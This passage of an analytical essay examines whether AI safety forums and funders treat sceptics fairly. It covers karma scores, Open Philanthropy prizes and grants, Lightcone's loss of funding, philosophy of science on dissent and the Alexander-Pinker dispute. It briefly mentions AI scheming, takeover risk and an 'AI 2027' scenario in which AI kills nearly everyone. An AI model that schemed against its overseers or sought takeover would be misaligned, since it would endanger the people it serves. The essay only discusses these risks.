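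These critiques are a biased sample because they are the ones people remember. The same two pages list many sceptical posts that scored under 20, and a few below zero. One entry in a funder's 2022 essay contest, which argued that human-level AI wasn't close, ended with a score of −8 and 24 comments. Little-known writers wrote most of the low-scoring posts. Some were probably poor, and others may have been decent essays that faced the same small bias as the essay in the worked example.

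Replies from the other side did not always do well either, as Soares's −17 on the EA Forum showed. Among essays posted there in January 2026, the Mechanize founders' scored 108, and one by Barnett against slowing AI down for the sake of the far future scored 64. A long rebuttal of Bentham's Bulldog's case for optimism scored 33, and Richard Yetter-Chappell's "The Basic Argument for AI Safety" scored 13. But other posts from that month on the forum's sceptical list scored as low as 11, so readers clearly weren't scoring essays by their conclusions alone.

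The EA Forum seems to have been particularly welcoming to insiders who admitted doubts. The highest-scoring post on its list, at 442, is Nuño Sempere's "highly personal skepticism braindump" on existential risk from AI, from January 2023. A survey of why effective altruists were sceptical about AI safety scored 293. Sempere was already well known there for reviewing other people's work, and readers who trusted him could enjoy having their assumptions questioned.

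## Whether safety funders pay and hire people who doubt AI doom

Much of the money for AI safety research comes from a few donors, so someone who loses their support has few other places to seek funding. Open Philanthropy, the largest of these donors, has sometimes paid people to argue against its views on AI.

### Prizes for challenging the funder

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy launched the AI Worldviews Contest, which asked for new considerations about when AI would transform society and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. According to Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the contest drew 135 entries. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists a total of $225,000 for the six winners:

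| Prize | Winner | Subject of the essay |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect powerful AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Evolution is no evidence that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | Scheming is less than 1 percent likely by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Estimating the risk of an AI takeover from comparable classes of event |
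| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitation probably won't cause an existential catastrophe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | How uncertainty about a forecast's inputs affects estimates of AI risk |

Halperin and his co-authors based their argument on interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be rich or dead soon. If investors thought powerful AI was close, they would therefore save less and borrow more, which would push up long-term interest rates. One reader, who had already written a rebuttal of the essay, was confused that the judges had rated it so highly.

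Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The forecasters rated the danger from AI lower than specialists did, and Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the funder's view. Superforecasters have since done worse than AI experts at predicting AI progress, which weakens the challenge somewhat. Open Philanthropy hadn't yet paid for the tournament when it recommended two grants to the institute in December 2022, worth $6.3 million over three years.

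A reader on the EA Forum asked how much less worried the funder now was. The organiser replied that the essays hadn't ended up "collectively moving our views a ton", and that this was true even of the employees who had judged them. The judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own opinions, so they predictably chose winners who were more sceptical than themselves.

Another reader was upset that the list of winners made Open Philanthropy seem to have decided that AI was becoming less urgent. This reader thought AI had never been more urgent and wanted the announcement to begin with Open Philanthropy's actual views.

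The judges disagreed from the start. Their estimates ranged from about 10 to 45 percent for the chance of human-level AI by 2043, and from about 5 to 50 percent for the chance of an existential catastrophe if such AI arrived by 2070. A judge who put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent could have agreed with much of what the winners wrote without changing that estimate. But even 5 percent is several times the extinction risk estimate that Pope and Belrose published later that year.

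The contest's rules listed the ways an essay could influence a judge, such as changing their best estimate or identifying the question that estimate depended on. Readers asked which essays had done this, and one later asked again. A few sentences from each judge would have shown whether the funder had learned something or had just paid for good arguments it didn't accept. Another reader feared that everyone's effort would be wasted because nobody outside the panel knew which points had convinced the judges.

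The prizes averaged about $1,667 per entry, and only about one entry in 22 won anything, so they were a welcome supplement to income from another job but too little to plan a career around.

### Grants to people with doubts

Longer grants are better evidence that safety funders will pay doubters. In April 2016, Open Philanthropy's staff spoke to Robin Hanson as part of their research on AI risk, and the conversation focused on why he doubted that AI would take off suddenly (Open Philanthropy, *Professor Robin Hanson, Associate Professor of Economics, George Mason University*, 2016). Two months later they awarded him a three-year grant. It totaled $277,435, including $12,910 added in 2017 to cover the rising cost of releasing him from teaching (Open Philanthropy, *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios*, 2016).

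Hanson proposed to work out what would happen to society if human-level AI came from the steady accumulation of ordinary software, with nobody dominating the process. This scenario was close to his side of the debate with Yudkowsky. Open Philanthropy didn't think it was necessarily the most likely scenario, and its main worry was that it might later decide the scenario had been foreseeably very unlikely. But it funded him because it considered him an original thinker, wanted more scenarios analysed, and was fairly confident that nobody else would. The grant didn't guarantee him an audience, and he later complained of neglect.

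Open Philanthropy lists six grants to Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, totaling about $1.5 million: $32,000 in 2016, $100,000 in 2018, $50,000 in 2020, $364,893 in 2022, $620,000 in 2023, and $345,000 for a survey of AI experts. Grace published her essay on sixteen gaps in the case for AI risk in August 2022, and the largest grant came the following year. The essay evidently didn't stop Open Philanthropy from funding the group, though Grace still thought the risk was a reasonable concern.

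Nora Belrose is a better test because she thought the danger was small. Open Philanthropy recommended giving EleutherAI, an AI research group, $2,642,273 over four years to support her work and let her hire other researchers. Her colleague called dealing with the funder "a really pleasant and very easy experience". However, the money was for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and someone who expected AI to kill everyone could have proposed the same research.

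Funders also paid for philosophers to work on AI safety. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records a grant of $1,433,000 in February 2023 for a fellowship, a workshop and prizes at a machine learning conference. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered doctoral students and recent graduates $60,000 each to work on conceptual problems in the field from January to August 2023. Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists professors from Yale, Princeton and Duke alongside safety researchers such as Rohin Shah. The fellowship therefore brought in outsiders, but a philosopher who thought the subject overblown had little reason to apply.

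The Centre for the Governance of AI, which Ben Garfinkel went on to lead, received $1 million in May 2025 and $2.8 million in June. Open Philanthropy lists both as general support, so the centre could decide how to spend the money.

### Epoch AI and the founders of Mechanize

Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and makes forecasts, has received far more than any of these. Its *Funders* page lists about $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) since June 2022.

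In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch to found Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy. Epoch's list shows an $8.5 million grant from the same month. It isn't clear whether the grant or the departures came first, and the dates may not be exact. Epoch dates an earlier grant of $4,132,488 to April 2024, but Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) dates it to February 2025. Coefficient Giving kept funding Epoch after the departures, giving it another $26 million in 2026, including $22.7 million that October.

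By then the funder almost certainly knew about the doubts at Epoch. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, had written on the EA Forum that he helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. On balance, he supported faster AI development. He wasn't very worried about a violent takeover, but he worried that a few people would gain too much power or that humanity would gradually lose its influence. Epoch says that its staff are split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and that the organisation is neutral.

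Others were angry. One of Mechanize's founders complained that a prominent effective altruist had called him a "sellout and traitor" just for co-founding an AI company. A forum user replied that the critic was instead objecting to the founder accepting money meant to make AI safer and then allegedly using the results to speed AI up. Another user asked whether Epoch should return unspent donations if its views had changed since it raised them. Someone else pointed out that Barnett had been very open about his opinions, so donors who cared could have asked more questions.

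The founders count as marginalised here only if people turned on them for their beliefs, and the forum critics mostly objected to what the founders did. *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* (Dyos, 2025) describes a backlash to the plan to replace all human workers, a plan many people would dislike whatever they thought about extinction. But the founders' beliefs and actions are hard to separate, because starting the company was sensible if they were right that the danger is small and the benefits huge.

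### Paying a doubter and paying for the doubt

A funder can employ a sceptic for years without paying for any scepticism. The grants and prizes above differ in whether the doubt was part of the work:

| Recipient | Amount | Work | Was doubt part of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | $277,435 | Scenarios of gradual AI progress with no dominant project | Yes, as an assumption |
| Contest winners | $225,000 | Essays challenging the funder's views | Yes |
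| Forecasting Research Institute (prize) | $75,000 | Report on the 2022 tournament | Yes, in its results |
| AI Impacts | About $1.5 million | Research on the future of AI | Only when the findings supported it |
| Belrose at EleutherAI | $2.6 million | Interpretability | No |
| Epoch AI | $47.8 million | Data and forecasts | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute (grants) | $6.3 million | Later forecasting research | No |
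| Philosophy fellowship and prizes | $1.4 million | Conceptual problems in AI safety, and other projects | No |

The top three rows add up to about $577,000, which is roughly 1 percent of the total and about a tenth of 1 percent of the $530 million that Justen counted for AI risk. There may be other grants of the same kind, but it would take a great many to raise these shares much.

Neutral research can still help sceptics. AI Impacts' history of sudden jumps in technology gave people a reason to doubt a fast takeoff, without anyone having to choose that conclusion in advance. A researcher with an open question may also be more persuasive than one paid to reach a particular answer. But neutral research won't necessarily produce the strongest case against the funder's view, because someone has to work specifically on finding and defending that case.

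Funders have a selfish reason to pay for sceptical research. Suppose a funder plans to spend $1 billion on AI safety, and a sceptic's research has a 1 percent chance of showing that a tenth of the money would do no good. On average the research would save 0.01 × 0.1 × $1 billion, or $1 million, which would cover more than three grants the size of Hanson's. A funder who thinks the sceptics have already made their best arguments would put the chance lower. The funder would also have to be willing to act on the result to save any money.

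### The funder leaves LessWrong

LessWrong has lost safety funding, which suggests that funders do not simply reward pessimism about AI. Its parent organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, also built the websites for the "AI 2027" scenario and for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support (2023)* (2023) lists $2.96 million over two years, made up of $2.59 million for LessWrong and new projects and a $370,000 "exit grant", a last payment for Lightcone's other work.

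Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, later stopped accepting any recommendation to fund Lightcone. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's* quotes Lightcone's complaint that most of the Open Philanthropy staff who worked on AI safety still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. At least one of them, a grantmaker who had worked on several of the Lightcone grants, has agreed in public, writing that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive" for getting more people and knowledge into AI safety.

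After Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several areas, which made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving, co-founder Dustin Moskovitz explained his reasons on the EA Forum. He wrote that, besides money, every grant took energy and attention and caused him stress, and that he wanted to take this on for projects he strongly believed in. He disliked the phrase "PR risk" because it made his reasons sound narrower than they were. He also thought rationalists, the community around LessWrong, made room for fringe opinions. He wrote that he couldn't control the norms other people chose, but he could decide whether to support them with his money.

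Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, gave a different account in the 2025 podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He claimed that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, according to Habryka, a good project's risk of embarrassment had to be obviously low, not just low. Open Philanthropy declined to send a guest but supplied a written response. A commenter who admitted knowing little of the background suspected that Moskovitz mainly had a moral objection to racism he saw among rationalists, and that reputation was a secondary concern.

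None of these explanations involves how dangerous Lightcone thinks AI is. Lightcone lost its largest funder even though many of the staff who evaluated its work apparently wanted to keep funding it. That should worry dissenters of every kind, because they too could lose a grant after persuading the staff who evaluate them.

Moskovitz conceded part of this. After Habryka described how the changes affected people at Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He hadn't intended it and promised to try to reduce it. He was relying on Habryka's account of how they felt because he didn't work in their office. Still, few donors would admit as much to a critic who had told them in the same discussion that their giving was bad for the world.

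Another group that warns of extinction also lost its support. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) lists $1,866,559 to keep the centre running for about a year. The exit grant came only eight months after the grant for the philosophy fellowship. The entry gives no reason for the exit, so little can be concluded from it.

Lightcone Infrastructure survived on money from other donors. It had warned that it would probably shut down if it raised less than about $1.4 million for 2026. By June 2026, *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 towards a goal of $2 million.

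### Who hires dissenters

Most of the dissenters outside philosophy have had jobs in or near AI research. Alex Turner works on alignment at Google DeepMind. Rohin Shah, one of the hopeful researchers AI Impacts interviewed in 2019, was working there by 2023. Belrose was head of interpretability at EleutherAI, and Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil worked at Epoch before they started their own company. Hanson has tenure. These careers show there is no blanket ban on hiring doubters, but the employers mostly wanted technical or empirical work and weren't paying anyone to argue that AI is safe.

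Google DeepMind also builds AI, so it has less reason than a charity to prefer people who think AI will end in disaster. A forum user worried that financial incentives might favour optimists instead. The user argued that if optimists can easily find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic, the pay will distort the debate even if they are honest. At least one person who defended Mechanize on the EA Forum had invested in it, and disclosed this.

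None of the grant records above lists the recipient's estimate of AI risk as a reason for the grant. Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved from Yudkowsky's institute to Open Philanthropy, gave the clearest statement about refusals. He explained that Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of opportunities for a wide variety of reasons, so people couldn't infer the reason from a refusal alone.

In *lukeprog's quick takes*, the user lukeprog described one restriction based on opinion, but it was about politics. He wrote that Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, though the boundaries were fuzzy and might change. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would now consider a wider range of such projects. Good Ventures had also resumed funding research on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, one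 of the subjects it had dropped.

Employers can favour people who agree with them without having a written rule. After the Mechanize founders left Epoch, one forum user concluded that organisations should hire for "value alignment". Another noted that people mean different things by the phrase. It could mean that an applicant cares about preventing a catastrophe, or that they think one is likely. A safety charity can reasonably require the first. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent may care about it as much as anyone, since a 1 percent chance of everyone dying is still terrible, but an interviewer might mistake the low estimate for a lack of commitment.

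Evidence on whether job-seekers hide their doubts is mostly testimony, such as the warnings Cremer and Kemp heard about funders. The experts who surprised McLean with their disagreements may have been keeping quiet, or perhaps nobody had asked them. A useful survey would anonymously ask applicants how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they have ever hidden that estimate from an employer or funder. It should also include the most pessimistic applicants, who may feel they have to sound more hopeful when they apply to an AI company.

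### What a list of funded sceptics leaves out

It's tempting to count the sceptics who got money and conclude that the funders are fair. But the same list could come from a fair funder or a biased one. Suppose two funders each support 100 worried applicants and ten doubters:

| | Worried applicants | Funded | Doubting applicants | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder A | 200 | 100 (50%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
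| Funder B | 200 | 100 (50%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |

Funder A and Funder B would publish the same 110 names, even though Funder A treats worried applicants and doubters alike and Funder B is five times as likely to fund a worried applicant as a doubter. To tell the two funders apart, we would need to know which applicants they refused, and grants databases don't list those.

Even those numbers could be misleading. If doubters expect a refusal, only the most confident or best qualified will apply, and they ought to succeed more often than other applicants. Equal success rates would then suggest bias. On the other hand, Funder B's doubters might have submitted worse proposals. A fairer test would give reviewers proposals of similar quality without the applicants' names or opinions, though this wouldn't work for projects meant to challenge the case for AI risk.

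The sceptics discussed here are also unusually well qualified. Hanson already had a published book and a plan when Open Philanthropy became interested, and Belrose had a research record at EleutherAI. Their grants show that doubters with strong qualifications can get money. Unknown researchers may have a much harder time, whether they share these doubts or think AI will kill everyone.

### More money and more donors

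The amounts have grown quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives these figures for four of the larger donors:

| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

Coefficient Giving accounted for about 82 percent of these four donors' giving in 2025, but about 59 percent of what they expected to give in 2026. These figures are rough because money that one donor gives through another may be counted twice. If they are about right, a researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down now has more places to apply. When Good Ventures announced its cuts, Open Philanthropy itself called the field's heavy reliance on one donor a structural risk.

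More donors will help dissenters only if the donors don't all think alike. The OpenAI Foundation had two people working on AI safety grants, compared with Coefficient Giving's 70, so it may well depend on other people's judgement. Its money also comes from an AI company's success, and more such money will probably follow. *Fortune* reported in "Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk..." (October 2026) that Anthropic had filed to go public and that its seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity.

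Many of these new donors will think AI is dangerous but have worked at a company that builds it. They may be open to an optimist like Turner, who still works on alignment. They have less reason to pay someone who thinks safety research is a waste of money, or someone who wants their company to stop. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) takes the latter view and argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI.

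## Telling a fair dismissal from the exclusion of dissent

A refused grant or an ignored essay is, by itself, little evidence of whether a community treats dissent fairly. Its members may have ignored a weak critique because their time is limited, or a strong one because they didn't want to hear it. The critic can't tell which from their silence, and even in the second case the members may sincerely believe that the argument wasn't good enough. Attention doesn't prove much either, since people will answer a weak argument at length if a famous person makes it.

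Philosophers of science have worked on this problem for decades, mostly in cases such as smoking and climate change, where the evidence is much better than for AI risk.

### Longino's conditions for useful criticism

Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), starts from the point that data never settle a theory on their own. People need background assumptions to decide what the data are evidence for. A well-behaved AI, for instance, is reassuring to someone who assumes that training shapes an AI's goals, but not to someone who assumes that it might be scheming. If everyone in a field shares an assumption, they may stop noticing it. Longino's remedy is criticism from people with other points of view, and she sets four conditions for it to work:

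1. There are publicly recognised venues for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions.
2. The community takes up criticism. Tolerating dissent isn't enough, and its beliefs must change over time in response.
3. There are public standards that critics can appeal to, and these standards are themselves open to criticism.
4. Members have equal intellectual authority, so that agreement doesn't come from political or economic power or from excluding people.

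The last condition doesn't give everyone an equal say on every subject regardless of their training or record. In Longino's later work, it became "tempered equality", as Rolin (2021) notes.

The AI safety community has plenty of public venues for criticism. Its move away from fast takeoff looks like what Longino calls uptake, though it would count only if criticism caused the change. The community does worse on shared standards, because its members can't agree on which objections are strong or on a single statement of the basic case.

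Equality is harder to judge. Weighted votes could count as tempered equality, since they give more say to people with a record on the site. But karma measures how much earlier voters liked someone's writing, not the writer's training or accuracy. In a field that depends on a few donors, economic power is also a concern, even if the donors mean well.

Longino's standards also let a community ignore criticism that doesn't affect its goals. A safety charity's staff can reasonably ignore someone who tells them to buy malaria nets instead, because that person is disputing the charity's goals. But they should listen to someone who tells them that scheming is unlikely, since that disputes whether their work will achieve those goals. David Thorstad makes both kinds of criticism, which gives people an easy excuse to ignore the second kind along with the first.

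These conditions describe a whole community, so they can't settle whether it treated one critic fairly. Some philosophers apply them to the critics instead, arguing that dissenters deserve a hearing only if they respond to criticism and share some of the field's standards. Intemann and de Melo-Martín, in *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?* (2014), conclude that this fails as a test. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021), asks who would judge whether a dissenter has ignored criticism or still has a genuine concern. Anyone judging whether Nora Belrose or Evan Hubinger had ignored the other's criticism, for example, would have to take a side in their argument.

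### When dissent does harm

Most philosophers think dissent is good for science, but Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, argue that some of it slows research down. It can force scientists to keep answering useless objections and make them afraid to defend their conclusions.

Their main example is the "hockey stick" graph, in which Michael Mann and two colleagues showed temperatures in the northern hemisphere rising sharply in the twentieth century. Two critics who weren't climate scientists claimed to have refuted it, but they had used an incorrect version of the data. In a later paper they treated the pattern that represented global warming as noise and threw it out. Climate scientists quickly dismissed both attempts, but newspapers and politicians didn't. In 2005 a congressman, Joe Barton, demanded Mann's funding sources, computer code and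 research history, and falsely implied that he had the legal power to compel answers. Mann had to hire lawyers and lost a lot of time.

The critics' motives are a poor guide to what is wrong in such cases. Biddle and Leuschner consider the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that offered scientists $10,000 for results contradicting a major climate report. They object to the offer, but not simply because it rewarded one conclusion or served a political agenda. Scientists often set out to get a particular result, and a desire for fame or money can lead them to try approaches that others neglect. Motives are also very hard to prove.

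They propose four conditions instead. If dissent meets all of them, it is harmful:

- Wrongly rejecting the accepted view would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks established standards.
- The dissenters won't accept risks to producers, such as lost profits, and put the public at risk to avoid them.
- The producers' risks and the public's risks fall largely on different people.

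The tobacco industry's long campaign to deny that smoking causes cancer meets all four.

The conditions don't fit AI optimists well. Wrongly rejecting a warning of human extinction risks a severe outcome, so every optimist meets the first condition, however careful their work. The second is hard to apply in a field with so few settled standards. The founders of Mechanize might meet the third, because they run an AI company and oppose slowing AI down, but Thorstad seems not to, because he would rather spend the money on poverty and disease. The fourth is doubtful too, because the owners of AI companies would get more of the profits than most people but would die with everyone else in an extinction. None of this proves that the optimists' dissent is useful, because the conditions were meant to identify only some harmful dissent.

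De Melo-Martín and Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), argue that all the usual tests for bad dissent are flawed and that acting on them could make matters worse. Miller reports their point that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who question childhood vaccines, go against the financial interests of drug companies. Biddle and Leuschner's conditions therefore miss two of the clearest cases of harmful dissent. The rule about standards also fails when the two sides disagree about whether anyone broke one, for example because one sees a signal where the other sees noise. Furman, in a review of the book, gives their examples of people scientists would lose if they excluded everyone with a financial stake. One is Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who had investments in the industry, and another is a former chair of the UN's climate panel who had invested in alternative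 energy.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann think a society can tolerate a lot of bad dissent if people trust its scientists. As South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki turned to fringe AIDS researchers because he suspected mainstream scientists of racism, and about 330,000 avoidable deaths followed. On this view, a community that wants people to believe its warnings should worry more about looking fair than about silencing bad critics. That seems right for AI safety, where outsiders can't check most of the arguments themselves.

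But Leuschner, in *Is it appropriate to 'target' inappropriate dissent?*, replies that people still need to expose manufactured doubt. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tries to do this for a wave of social media attacks that followed a public resignation over AI risk. He argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the attacks, though he grants that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI. If he is right, the campaign is much more like the tobacco case than anything Hanson or Belrose wrote is, and it would be unfair to treat Hanson or Belrose as part of it.

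Miller tries to repair the tests, and one of his conditions is that nobody may set standards of evidence that they know will probably rule out an unwelcome result. An industry researcher set such a standard after a 2001 experiment in which almost all the ladybirds fed genetically modified corn had died after eight days. In a later experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. Someone who counts every misbehaving AI as proof of danger, but never counts good behaviour as evidence of safety, breaks Miller's rule. So does an optimist who dismisses every worrying experiment as artificial.

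### Four practical checks

The philosophers' dispute suggests looking at how people responded to a critic instead of trying to certify the critic as legitimate. Four questions are fairly easy to ask:

1. Can opponents restate the critique in a way its author accepts?
2. If they say that someone has already refuted it, does that refutation exist, and does it address this argument?
3. Do they treat equally weak work on their own side in the same way?
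4. Does the penalty fall on the argument or on the person?

A good restatement, even an unfriendly one, shows that the opponents understood what they rejected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, attacked an essay by Alexander about whether people worried about AI should mainly urge its developers to stop. He called many of the essay's arguments "quite poor", but set out what he took Alexander's main claims to be before answering them, so readers could check whether he had them right. Authors can abuse this check, since anyone losing an argument can always say that nobody has understood it.

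People often cite a standard rebuttal without linking to it. In a small field they may do this in good faith, because everyone they know has heard it, but a critic can't answer an argument that nobody has written down. Sometimes a written rebuttal exists but addresses a different argument. Philip Trammell's asteroid example, for instance, answers one of Thorstad's papers on longtermism but not his doubts about an intelligence explosion.

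Penalties on people are the clearest warning sign that a community is excluding dissent, especially when the critic shares its aims. Siegel had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities before he criticised other anti-smoking campaigners for exaggerating the effects of secondhand smoke. By his account in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, fellow campaigners then called him a traitor, accused him of taking tobacco money and expelled him from a policy mailing list. The organiser who removed him apparently objected to his posts, and might describe the events differently. But even if Siegel was wrong about the science, accusing him of taking secret funding doesn't address his argument.

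Here is how the main cases do on the four checks. "Missing" means that there isn't good public evidence either way.

| Critic | Author accepts a restatement | Real, relevant rebuttal | Weak orthodox work treated alike | Penalty on the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Missing | Yes, on gradual takeover | Missing, though one opponent admitted a tilt | Neglect, but no known loss of work or money |
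| Grace | Missing | Yes for many objections, not all | Missing | None known |
| Belrose and Pope | Disputed | Yes, but Hubinger hadn't published his in full | Missing | Some harsh remarks, no known loss of work |
| Thorstad | Missing | Partly, and more on longtermism than on AI | Missing | None known |
| Rate-limited users | Missing | Missing | Moderators limited some pessimists too, but the totals are missing | Yes, by design |

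The rate-limited users fared worst, partly because a rate limit always restricts a person, and partly because moderators didn't always explain their decisions. Even so, restricting people may be the only practical way to run a forum.

Grace fares best, and still has the respect of people who are more worried. In October 2026, Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* relied on a survey of 1,580 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. Over half of the researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similar disaster. Alexander cited the survey to show that independent experts are worried too, so his use of it doesn't show how he would treat a finding he disliked.

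### Alexander and Pinker

The psychologist Steven Pinker, who expressed doubts about AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, is a useful comparison because he doesn't belong to the community and so isn't a dissenter in the sense used here. Alexander is a respected insider who co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. In one of its endings, AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In September 2026 Alexander, irritated by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that debates reward clever put-downs and reduce complicated questions to two sides. He apologised for any unintended offence and wrote that he admired Alexander immensely. He still considered most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", but said this was a criticism of ideas, not people.

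Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that debates were a bad way to find the truth and took Pinker's four arguments in order, quoting the first in full before answering it. Pinker had argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep going up, that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can only learn about the world by observation and experiment.

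Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will at some point surpass people. He also went through Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 both had joined an argument about why GPT-3 couldn't reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 did the sum easily. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". By the time of the letter, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Alexander added that mental abilities tend to rise together in people, rats and other animals, and that the AI models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

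This is a strong answer to anyone who expected AI to stop improving. It is a weaker answer to Pinker's point about experiments, because a system can do well on every test people give it and still have to wait for a laboratory result. One of the main disagreements about takeoff is how much that waiting would slow it down.

Alexander also criticized Pinker personally, calling his public writing on AI "dishonorable" and saying he would have enjoyed reading it aloud on a stage and watching Pinker squirm. He had earlier accused Pinker of making or sharing claims that people fear AI because they are male, that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid. Pinker was puzzled by this and denied having insulted him.

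The word "stubborn", which Alexander also used, rests on dated predictions that anyone can look up. "Dishonorable" judges Pinker's character, which is fair only if he really did spread those claims. If he did, his distinction between ideas and people is a weak defence, because saying that someone's lifestyle makes them untrustworthy attacks the person. Alexander's complaint would then be about Pinker's conduct rather than his conclusion. But in an essay quoted in the online collection *Steven Pinker*, Alexander had once told readers that it made no sense to ask whether they respected Pinker. He said they should treat him as a "black box" that produces arguments, and judge the arguments.

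On 23 November, Pinker published a much longer essay on the subject, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opens with the biological weapons from "AI 2027" and notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice, gives Pinker's verdict on such estimates as "moods with decimal points". Robbins thought the two men agreed that AI was dangerous and needed regulation, and mostly disagreed about what kind of thing it is. For example, Pinker takes comfort from AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over that control.

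Pinker got a faster and fuller answer than most of the insiders. One of the best-known writers in the community replied to him in detail within ten days of his letter. An unknown critic with the same arguments would probably have got a link to some background reading. Pinker's character was also judged more harshly than Grace's or Thorstad's, but he was famous and had a magazine to publish him, so the community had no job, grant or forum account to take away from him.

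### A blind test, with invented numbers

None of these cases shows how readers would have treated an equally weak piece from the other side. Researchers could test this by collecting old forum posts about AI risk, removing the authors' names, the votes and the comments, and asking raters to judge how well each post was argued. They could then compare the votes that critical and orthodox posts of the same quality had received.

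Suppose they collected 100 posts of each kind and got these results. All the numbers are invented:

| Raters' judgement | Orthodox posts | Their average karma | Critical posts | Their average karma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 5 | 60 | −5 |
| Middling | 50 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Strong | 30 | 80 | 10 | 95 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 100 | 12.5 |

In this example, orthodox posts score 27.5 points higher than critical ones on average, but that gap overstates readers' prejudice because most of the critical posts are weak. If the orthodox posts had the same mix of quality, with 60 weak, 30 middling and 10 strong, they would average 20 points instead of 40. Quality therefore accounts for 20 points of the gap, and the other 7.5 come from readers treating posts of the same quality differently.

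Both sides could find support in these figures. The best critiques do better than the best orthodox posts, as the LessWrong team believes. But most critics don't write posts that good, and they each lose 10 points for disagreeing with the orthodox view.

The researchers would need far more posts than this. With only ten strong critiques, a single post that scored 500 points higher would raise their average by 50. They would also have to account for writers' fame, because the original voters saw the names and the raters wouldn't. If the best-known writers are mostly worried about AI, their popularity could look like prejudice against sceptics. The test would also miss posts that people were too discouraged to write, including any that former members would have written had they stayed.

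The biggest difficulty is that raters who share the community's views may make the same mistakes as its voters, since they can still see a post's conclusion even when its author is hidden. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10, and an orthodox post rated 5 usually earns 30 points while one rated 6 earns 40. A sceptical essay deserves a 6, but readers find its conclusion implausible and give it only 30 points. Fair raters would give it a 6 and discover that it had lost 10 points. Raters with the readers' prejudice would give it a 5 and conclude that the forum was fair, because 30 points is what a 5 usually earns. Sceptical raters could make the opposite mistake and find prejudice where there was none.

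Recruiting raters from both camps, and others with no stake in the subject, would help if the researchers published each group's results separately. If raters who worry about AI risk also found that critics' posts got fewer votes than other posts of equal quality, the finding would be hard to dismiss. If only the sceptical raters found this, the two sides would still disagree about which posts were good.

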